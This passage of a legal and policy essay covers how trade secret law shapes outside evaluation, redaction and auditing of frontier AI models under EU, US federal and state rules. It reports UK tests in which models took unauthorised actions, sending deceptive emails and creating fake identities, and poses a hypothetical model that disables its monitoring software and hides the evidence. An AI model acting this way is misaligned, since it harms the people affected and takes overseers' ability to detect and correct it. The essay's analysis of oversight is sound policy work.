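Protecting trade secrets is not a separate excuse, which makes sense because the evaluators have already agreed to confidentiality. But a developer might offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, then report that it could not find an evaluator. The AI Office would notice this only if it looked at the terms as well as the length of the search.

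The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not precisely define that term. The standard can be current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a large improvement in abilities, and white-box access a step change.

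That reading of the Code is sensible, but it is the paper's proposal and doesn't bind developers. A developer could defend black-box testing as best practice simply because most of its competitors allow nothing deeper. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the companies would effectively set their own legal standard.

### Researchers and platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act treats outside researchers more generously. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives approved researchers a way to get these companies' internal data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. It works as follows:

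1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator approves the researchers and sends the platform a request for the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets.
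4. A platform that objects must propose another way to provide the data, or suggest other data that would serve the same purpose.
5. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

Claiming a trade secret therefore starts a negotiation about how to provide access. For example, a platform that doesn't want to hand over its recommendation data might offer to let researchers analyse it in a secure room. Under the act's preamble, a company's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs.

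The AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right to see inside a model. The Commission can appoint experts under Article 92, but a university group that suspects a model has a hidden objective has to persuade the Commission to investigate or the developer to let it in. Like the inspections in the copyright suits, a rule like Article 40 would work better for documents than for experiments on weights. Fifteen days might be too short to set up secure access for such experiments.

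### The US testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main AI testing unit. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. AI CERTs reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and that its agreements cover unreleased models and allow testing in classified and unclassified settings.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results within the government.

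Trade secret law didn't require this pause. CAISI could have kept publishing results with the developers' consent or without the confidential details. There is good reason to withhold a report that explains how to get a model to attack a power grid, but that reason doesn't apply to every finding. For example, CAISI could report that a model's hacking ability had doubled since the previous version without explaining how to use it for an attack.

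### The White House framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a commentary on the legal site Lawfare. The order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

Officials briefed companies on the finished framework on August 4. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Outsiders would need to see these terms to know what the government had promised developers in return for access.

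Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, testers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log access in detail. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and some smaller laboratories worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

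Criticism came from several political directions. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

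Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. It wanted to know, among other things, what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority the government has for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The first release, in September, was 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release the key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

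The government did have to list what it was withholding and why. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations or legal advice |
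| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The government claimed confidential business information under Exemption 4 only for the names of the trusted partners, not for the framework itself, because it had derived the names from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. A customer list is a classic trade secret, so this claim is plausible. But the names also reveal a government decision about who could use a powerful model before its release. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

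The administration has also asked companies to hire their own auditors. In September, six developers and chipmakers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

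These auditors could reveal more than the government has, but the public has no legal way to force them to. The Freedom of Information Act covers records that federal agencies hold, so it doesn't cover a report that stays with the auditor and the developer. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't normally bind a private auditor. The contract would determine what the auditor could publish, as it does for METR and Transluce.

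### Anthropic and the British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute needs developers' cooperation to access unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing there, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

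Semafor gave no reason for Anthropic's decision. Conner asks whether the White House framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that could explain the refusal, but nobody outside the process can check because the framework is secret. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, so it was not refusing all outside evaluation.

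The British institute had recently published unflattering results about Anthropic. During its cybersecurity tests in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No evidence connects those results with Anthropic's decision in September.

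The British tests show that a government can publish an important finding without revealing core secrets. The institute had turned off some of the models' safety filters, which an ordinary customer can't do. It also admitted that it had deliberately given the models internet access and was building better controls. Readers learned what the models did and what went wrong with the test, but nothing about how either company had trained its model.

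### Whether the secrecy is worth it

Governments have good reason to promise confidentiality when testing is voluntary. A developer that expects officials to pass its training methods to competitors won't take part, and then neither the government nor the public learns anything. Officials may also get franker answers in private, because an engineer is more likely to admit that a safeguard works badly if the admission won't be published.

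This reason for confidentiality is weaker in the EU, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate. Confidentiality still protects the company's property, and it may make the company less likely to fight a request in court. But the Commission risks less by publishing information than an agency that has to persuade developers to keep cooperating.

Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the government is doing its job. If officials approve a dangerous model after a careless review, the public may find out only when something goes wrong. Officials could also delay a model because they dislike the company that made it. Allen points out that the Trump administration has already retaliated against an AI company that limited how the government could use its technology. A developer whose model was delayed might not complain, since it would need the same officials to review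 its next one.

The government's rules for choosing and testing models are not a company's trade secrets, so the government could publish most of them and withhold only the classified tests. After each review, it could also name the model and report how long the testing took, what access the testers had and whether they found a serious danger. Some developers would object to disclosing whether testers found a danger, but very few would lose a competitive advantage if the other details were published.

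Congress could privately check what is withheld from the public. The Freedom of Information Act does not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could ask for the unredacted framework and the test results behind it. Its members could question officials about a specific decision without making a developer's secrets public. But voters would still have to trust the committee, and one controlled by the president's party might not ask hard questions.

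## Duties to publish, redaction and the Takings Clause

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety documents, so the public's access to information no longer depends entirely on what contracts and government agencies allow. Both laws let developers remove trade secrets before publishing. A state that wanted to forbid these redactions would have to consider the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Trade secrets can count as property under the clause.

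### What the two laws require

California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and much of its text matches SB 53.

The main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Neither law requires them to use outside evaluators.

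A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in every version it publishes, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also "retain the unredacted information for five years". New York's wording, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is almost identical.

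These conditions apply to text that a developer deletes, but not to details it never writes down. A developer that blacks out the number of questions in a biological risk test has to explain why, but it can avoid this by writing only that it tests its models for biological risk. New York's law addresses this problem slightly better than California's. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each required topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, so New York could more easily object to a vague framework.

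Anthropic clearly marked where text was missing from its 2025 report on sabotage, before either law applied. The public version of its August 2026 risk report was worded more firmly than the private version, and outsiders learned this only from METR. A rule about marking deletions would not necessarily have revealed that difference.

### Who can challenge a redaction

Neither law sets up a procedure for contesting a redaction. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. Large developers can face this penalty for failing to publish "a compliant document", so the Attorney General could argue that a framework with unnecessary redactions does not comply. A redaction must actually be "necessary", which suggests that a court could decide for itself whether it is, instead of accepting the developer's opinion.

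SB 53 gives the state no automatic right to see the unredacted framework. The state could probably get the retained copy through its general investigative powers or, after suing, through discovery. But the Attorney General would first have to suspect that something was wrong, perhaps with only a one-line justification to go on.

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for each later one. The text published by the New York State Senate rules out private lawsuits under the act, so an evaluator or journalist who doubts a redaction can complain to the Attorney General but can't sue the developer under it.

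Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer published that a model had refused every dangerous request, but redacted the finding that it complied once safety training was removed, the published statement might well be misleading. The ban is less useful against a redaction that leaves readers uninformed without misleading them.

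A risk assessment may also describe an outside evaluator's private test, but SB 53 mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. Andrea Martinez, writing for a business law review, thinks a developer could argue that other laws require it to redact the evaluator's secret. It is unclear what justification would be enough, or how much the developer could remove.

### The argument against unchecked redactions

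Hattingh criticised these rules in September 2025, when they were still in draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. The definition of a trade secret is so broad that a developer can often make some argument for a redaction. The developer has an incentive to do so even if the argument would lose in court, because it may want to hide the information for a less respectable reason and nobody is likely to check.

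Suppose a framework describes a test for biological risk but leaves out the score at which the developer would delay a release. The developer says competitors could learn from the number. That might be true if the number revealed how the test worked, but the developer might also be hiding a very lax standard. Readers can't tell which, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an official to find out.

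Hattingh considers it a more basic problem that a developer can lawfully redact genuine trade secrets, such as an easily copied safety test, even if readers then can't judge the risk. Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception under which a developer could not redact a trade secret if publishing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the information on other grounds, such as public safety, and the law could exempt model weights altogether.

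Hattingh also proposes a review procedure:

1. The developer sends the Attorney General its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The Attorney General checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another satisfactory way to disclose the information.
4. The public gets the updated framework.

Other industries already work under similar rules. Under federal law on hazardous chemicals, the government can make companies justify their secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition for a review. Several states have comparable rules for fracking.

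Hattingh thinks the exception matters more than the procedure, partly because it would affect what developers can expect from later laws. But the procedure would probably help readers of safety frameworks more at first, because many embarrassing test results are not trade secrets under the American definition, and an official could restore them without any new exception. The exception could also discourage developers from inventing better tests, or at least from describing them clearly, if they expected to have to share the details with competitors.

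Neither state adopted the exception or the procedure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that required annual independent audits and gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division unredacted safety protocols. The final act contains neither requirement, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists the audit among the provisions lawmakers dropped. California also considered annual audits, starting in 2030, in a version of SB 53 analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

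New York could still restore some outside access to the redacted text. The office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting and publication rules, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. It might use that power to ask for unredacted copies, though the act does not mention them. A separate state Senate bill, introduced by Andrew Gounardes, would provide for outside verifiers to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The developer would choose and hire the verifier, so the conflict of interest would remain, but someone outside the company might read the redacted text.

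### Monsanto and the tobacco companies

The leading case on forced disclosure of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. A later law let the agency publish such data to protect people or the environment from unreasonable risk. Hattingh explains that the Supreme Court's answer to whether disclosure was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

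The agency had promised to keep some of Monsanto's data secret, and the Court held that publishing that data would be a taking. Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning it had good reason to rely on the promise when it paid for the research and submitted the results. The Court found no taking for data submitted after the law changed, because by then Monsanto knew the agency might publish it.

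The Court left the law in place and held that Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government, so a government that is willing to pay can still publish. Hattingh incorrectly writes that the Court struck down part of the law.

Philip Morris won a broader victory in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law allowed the state to publish cigarette ingredients if doing so might reduce health risks. The state had never promised to keep the ingredients secret, but the federal appeals court for the First Circuit found that the company could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies withhold this information. The court invalidated the law.

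AI developers would cite *Philip Morris* to argue that long official silence can have the same legal effect as a promise. The decision does not bind federal courts in California or New York, and frontier AI has a much shorter legal tradition than tobacco. But Hattingh fears states are creating such a tradition now. If every transparency law exempts trade secrets, a developer could later say that it invested billions of dollars because it expected the exemption to continue.

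### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013, a different California law, has no trade secret exception. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, even for systems released as far back as 2022. The summary covers twelve topics, such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes personal information or material protected by intellectual property law.

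xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement of the law against it, arguing that the law took its property without compensation, violated its right to free speech and was unconstitutionally vague. xAI says its secret lies in which datasets it chooses and how it uses them. Its most ambitious takings argument is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, as if the state had seized a piece of land. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won that argument over a trade secret.

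xAI's more conventional argument is that the regulation interferes so much with its property that the state should have to pay. For this, a court weighs three factors from an earlier Supreme Court case, *Penn Central*:

- the economic damage to the owner
- the character of the government's action, including its public purpose
- whether the owner had a reasonable investment-backed expectation that it would not have to disclose the information

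Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do xAI much damage. If xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can say that it filters its data without explaining how. The summary is also of some use to the public, since the data's sources can point to likely biases and its dates can show where a model's knowledge may be out of date. Hattingh concedes, though, that the public's interest in this information is less obvious than its interest in knowing what is in food.

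On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that to win on the takings claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

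xAI could still win the case. Bernal wrote that it had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction normally requires a likelihood of winning. To prove its claim, xAI also has to describe its secret precisely enough to convince a judge without making it public. Courts can let the company file the details under seal.

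xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of November 28 the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a newsletter article. Bernal had paused the case in his own court, and developers still had to publish their summaries.

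Much of the dispute concerns how strictly the First Amendment limits laws that make companies publish facts about their products. The appeals court could decide the appeal mainly on that question and say little about trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about the institute's brief supporting disclosure, argues for a relaxed standard when a law helps people get accurate information about a product.

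xAI has meanwhile posted its own summary, which names broad categories such as public internet data. If California accepts a summary that general, AB 2013 probably threatens few real secrets. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could tell its rivals what data to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, but hardly for the public internet.

### A law requiring developers to publish their test methods

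Suppose California passed a law in 2027 that required developers to publish their full methods for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, with no exception for trade secrets. Suppose also that one developer had a test that cost $5 million to design and that a competitor could copy in a week. That developer would have a better takings claim than xAI, because it could identify a specific secret and would have to publish the method itself, not a summary.

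The strength of the claim would depend heavily on when the developer created the method and what the state had told it by then.

| History of the test method | Closest precedent | Takings claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gave it to the state under a promise of secrecy | Monsanto's data under the promise | Strong |
| The developer created it in 2026 and redacted it from its SB 53 framework | *Philip Morris* | Uncertain |
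| The developer created it after the new law took effect | Monsanto's data after the law changed | Weak |

The strong claim could arise if the developer had described the method in one of the confidential risk summaries that SB 53 requires it to send to the state. Officials would then be publishing something the developer had submitted because the law promised confidentiality.

The most common claim would have an uncertain outcome. A developer challenging a later California law that required more disclosure would argue that SB 53 expressly let it keep trade secrets out of its framework, which is more encouragement than Massachusetts had given Philip Morris. California could reply that SB 53 covers only redactions from documents published under that law, and doesn't promise that later laws won't require more. I expect New York would have a stronger defence than California, because the RAISE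 Act warns developers that the state may add publication requirements.

 

The size of the economic damage depends on whether the court compares the loss with the value of the secret or with the company's revenue. Publishing a safety test worth $5 million as a trade secret would destroy almost all of that value, but $5 million is only 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. If the court did find a taking, the state might have to pay roughly what the secret was worth. It could afford that for one safety test, but probably not for a frontier developer's whole training recipe.

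California would have a strong public purpose, since the test concerns a risk of mass death. That might not be enough, because Massachusetts lost even though it had a serious health reason for wanting to publish cigarette ingredients. Publishing every test question could also make the public less safe, since a developer could train its model to pass the test without removing the dangerous ability. A narrower law could require developers to publish what each test measures, how the model scored and how reliable the test is, while letting them keep the questions secret. Such a law would be easier to defend and would still give readers most of the information they need.

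### Showing the method to an evaluator instead

The developer's takings claim would be much weaker if the law required it to show the method to an evaluator with a duty of confidence. The method would still be protected as a trade secret, so the developer would lose much less than it would from publication.

If a secret is worth $100 million, publishing it could cost the developer the full amount. If the developer instead shares it only with an evaluator, and there is a 1 percent chance that the evaluator leaks it, the expected loss is $1 million, which good security could reduce further. The state would also find it easier to show that requiring evaluator access, rather than publication, was a reasonable way to protect the public. Hattingh similarly suggests, in xAI's favour, that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest in training data without public disclosure.

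Developers would also find it harder to claim that they expected complete secrecy, because they already show secrets to employees, contractors and some evaluators under confidentiality agreements. A developer could object that it chose those people itself, and its objection would be stronger if the state picked an evaluator who also worked for a competitor. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in the copyright cases could address this.

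A developer required to host embedded evaluators could bring a separate takings claim over its premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. But the Court indicated that reasonable health and safety inspections are generally not takings. A state would therefore do better to design the visits as safety inspections, with a clear purpose and limits on where evaluators can go and what they can copy.

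The evaluator's report could still reveal a secret to the public, which would bring back the stronger takings claim under *Monsanto*. A law could reduce that risk by giving the evaluator full access to the method but requiring publication only of the evaluator's conclusions and the reasons that don't reveal how to copy the test.

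## Legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers

An evaluator who finds something dangerous can often report it to the government in confidence without breaking American trade secret law. Publishing the finding is much riskier if the publication reveals a trade secret. Several proposals would give evaluators more protection, and they differ mainly in whom the evaluator could tell.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these protections. An embedded evaluator discovers that a developer's newest model switches off the software that monitors it and then hides the evidence. The cause is an unusual training step, which the developer keeps secret because it makes training much cheaper. The evaluator can describe the model's behaviour without revealing much, but would have to describe the training step to explain the behaviour and to warn other developers that may be using a similar step.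 METR had a milder version of this problem in November, when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence on how much AI was speeding up research.

### Reporting a danger to the government

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. The immunity, in 18 U.S.C. § 1833, covers individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers individuals who include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal.

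The immunity isn't limited to employees, so an evaluator's staff can use it. Employers have to mention it in confidentiality agreements with their employees, a term that in the statute includes contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement can't recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from that employee, according to the U.S. Code. The immunity doesn't excuse someone who breaks into a computer system to get the evidence.

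The immunity has three gaps that matter to evaluators. First, a danger is not necessarily a violation of law, and no general law forbids training a model that evades monitoring. The evaluator in the hypothetical case would need to suspect a more specific violation, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. Second, the immunity covers only trade secret claims, so the developer could still sue for breach of contract. A judge might well refuse to enforce a contract against somebody who reported a crime, but the evaluator couldn't be sure of that beforehand. Third, the statute protects "an individual", so it is unclear whether an organisation such as METR could claim the immunity.

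Under California's SB 53, frontier developers may not use a contract or policy to prevent certain employees from reporting a danger, or retaliate against them for reporting it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The danger doesn't have to be illegal. Employees can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

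These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An embedded evaluator may do the same work, but as an employee of METR or Transluce almost certainly doesn't qualify. The list of people an employee can tell also leaves out outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells an embedded evaluator that the monitoring has failed has less protection under SB 53 than one who tells the Attorney General. California could fix both problems with a short amendment.

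Neither American law protects publication. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator could probably disclose the training step to a federal official if they also suspected a violation, but would risk a lawsuit by describing it in a public report.

### Publishing a secret in Europe

Under Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, a court must dismiss a claim against somebody who disclosed a trade secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if that person acted to protect the general public interest. The person doesn't have to be an employee or tell an official first. The article also has exceptions for freedom of expression, including press freedom, for workers who tell their representatives, and for protecting a legitimate interest recognised by law.

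An outside evaluator could therefore qualify, but the result would depend on what the developer had done. A developer that has only just learned of the danger has not obviously done anything wrong, but it looks much worse if it knew before releasing the model. The evaluator would also have trouble explaining why the public needed to know about the training step as well as the behaviour.

A separate EU directive on whistleblowers sets more exact conditions. It covers contractors and their staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to reports of violations of the Act. The whistleblower normally has to report to an authority first, and can go public if nobody takes appropriate action within a set time. Someone who reasonably believes that the violation may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest can go public immediately. A whistleblower who meets these conditions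 can lawfully reveal a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the violation.

Under these rules, the evaluator in the hypothetical case might be able to publish everything if, for example, the developer had violated its duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce serious risks. But most embedded evaluators work in California under American contracts. A developer would sue there if it could, and an American judge applying American law would have little reason to use the European exceptions.

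### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

Researchers who test models without an invitation have to worry about the terms of use, because a developer can close their accounts or sue them for doing the things a safety test requires. Trade secret law is rarely a concern for these researchers, since nobody has shown them any secrets.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a solution in a 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by several of the same researchers, summarises their review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The developers' terms did not let researchers bypass the safeguards of models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (known as jailbreaking), even to study threats to national security. Some companies had suspended researchers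 who reported flaws. Yet many prominent developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

The proposal asks developers for a legal promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. Because a company may be tempted to treat its critics as acting in bad faith, the paper suggests letting an independent body, such as a university, decide who counts as a researcher, or at least giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

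Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection. Many companies promise not to sue them, and the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection for AI safety research.

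A developer could reasonably object that criminals, or competitors collecting answers for distillation, might pretend to be researchers. Vetting researchers in advance would prevent most of this, but would also exclude some good researchers who don't have a university post. A safe harbour could also require researchers to give the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

Developers have since done more to pay for selected tests than to offer a general safe harbour. The Stanford brief still found no comprehensive protection at any major developer in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered rewards of up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of dangerous questions. Participants had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI's 2025 program on biological risks required a confidentiality agreement. These programs are useful, but they authorise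 only the tests a company requests.

A safe harbour would do little in the hypothetical case. An uninvited researcher could publish everything they knew about the model without one, since none of it would be secret. But they probably wouldn't find the danger, because the monitoring software runs inside the company and they couldn't learn about the training step that caused the danger.

### The financial auditing model

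Other professionals regularly see a company's secrets and still tell the public something useful. An accountant who audits a listed American company can read its contracts, bank records and unpublished results. Professional rules forbid the accountant from disclosing confidential client information without consent, with exceptions such as a valid subpoena. The public receives a short opinion on whether the financial statements are fair, but not the underlying contracts.

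Anthropic gives a similar reason for its arrangement with METR, saying that evaluators with deep access can share evidence and reasoned conclusions about work the company can't fully publish.

American securities law also has a procedure for an auditor who discovers something seriously wrong:

1. An auditor who finds a likely illegal act tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows.
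2. If the act materially affects the accounts and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor may have to report formally to the whole board.
3. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets.
4. If the company doesn't, the auditor has one more business day to send the regulator its own report, even if it has resigned from the job.

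Private parties can't sue the auditor over the contents of that report. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the evaluator in the hypothetical case could describe the training step to a regulator without asking permission or risking a lawsuit. A duty to report would help the evaluator more than a right to report, because a developer would have less reason to resent an evaluator who had no choice.

In the early 2000s, auditors bound by professional secrecy rules still approved the false accounts of companies such as Enron. Companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to keep them happy. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

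AI auditors would also have no equivalent of accounting standards to apply, and Cotra thinks that talk of verifying and auditing has got ahead of the science. This is a good reason to be sceptical of an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to one who checks whether the monitoring software was on.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* adapts the accounting model to AI. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

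| Level | What the audit involves | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best existing practice as of January 2026 | Now, as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the whole company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks than AAL-2 | After more research |
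| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out any materially significant deception by the company | After more research |

These labels would keep readers from overrating a finding of "no serious problems," which means little if the auditor relied on the developer's description of its own monitoring. In the hypothetical case, an AAL-1 auditor could easily miss the danger, while an AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find it because they would rely less on the company's statements.

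The paper proposes letting auditors interview staff and see training processes, model internals, governance records and the allocation of computing power. The company could show its most sensitive information to only a few members of the audit team, on its premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. This is a sensible way to handle a secret training step, though the other auditors would have to trust their colleagues' interpretation of it.

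A high assurance level doesn't give the auditor a right to publish. Under the proposal, the full report goes to the company's board and executives and sometimes to a regulator, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. The board in the hypothetical case would therefore learn about the training step, but competitors using a similar step might not.

The paper also recommends legal safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices, a condition meant to keep careless auditors liable for bad work. To stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, it recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. Government-approved standards and a body similar to the accounting board would keep auditors in check.

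### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would turn parts of this model into law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to have an annual outside compliance audit, and the very largest to also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization."

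| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, measured over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
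| Access | All information, staff and systems reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The same |
| Secrecy terms | The developer can restrict notes and copying, and require confidentiality and review on its premises | The developer can set reasonable rules "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |

The bill treats trade secrets as a reason to control how reviewers handle information, but not to keep it from them. A developer that refused a verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. No private evaluator has comparable power today. The verifier would also have to describe in its report any important limit on its access.

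The secrecy terms for compliance auditors are less satisfactory. An auditor who can't take notes may struggle to check a long set of training records. The "narrowly tailored" standard for verifiers is better because it gives them grounds to object to a rule that makes their work impractical.

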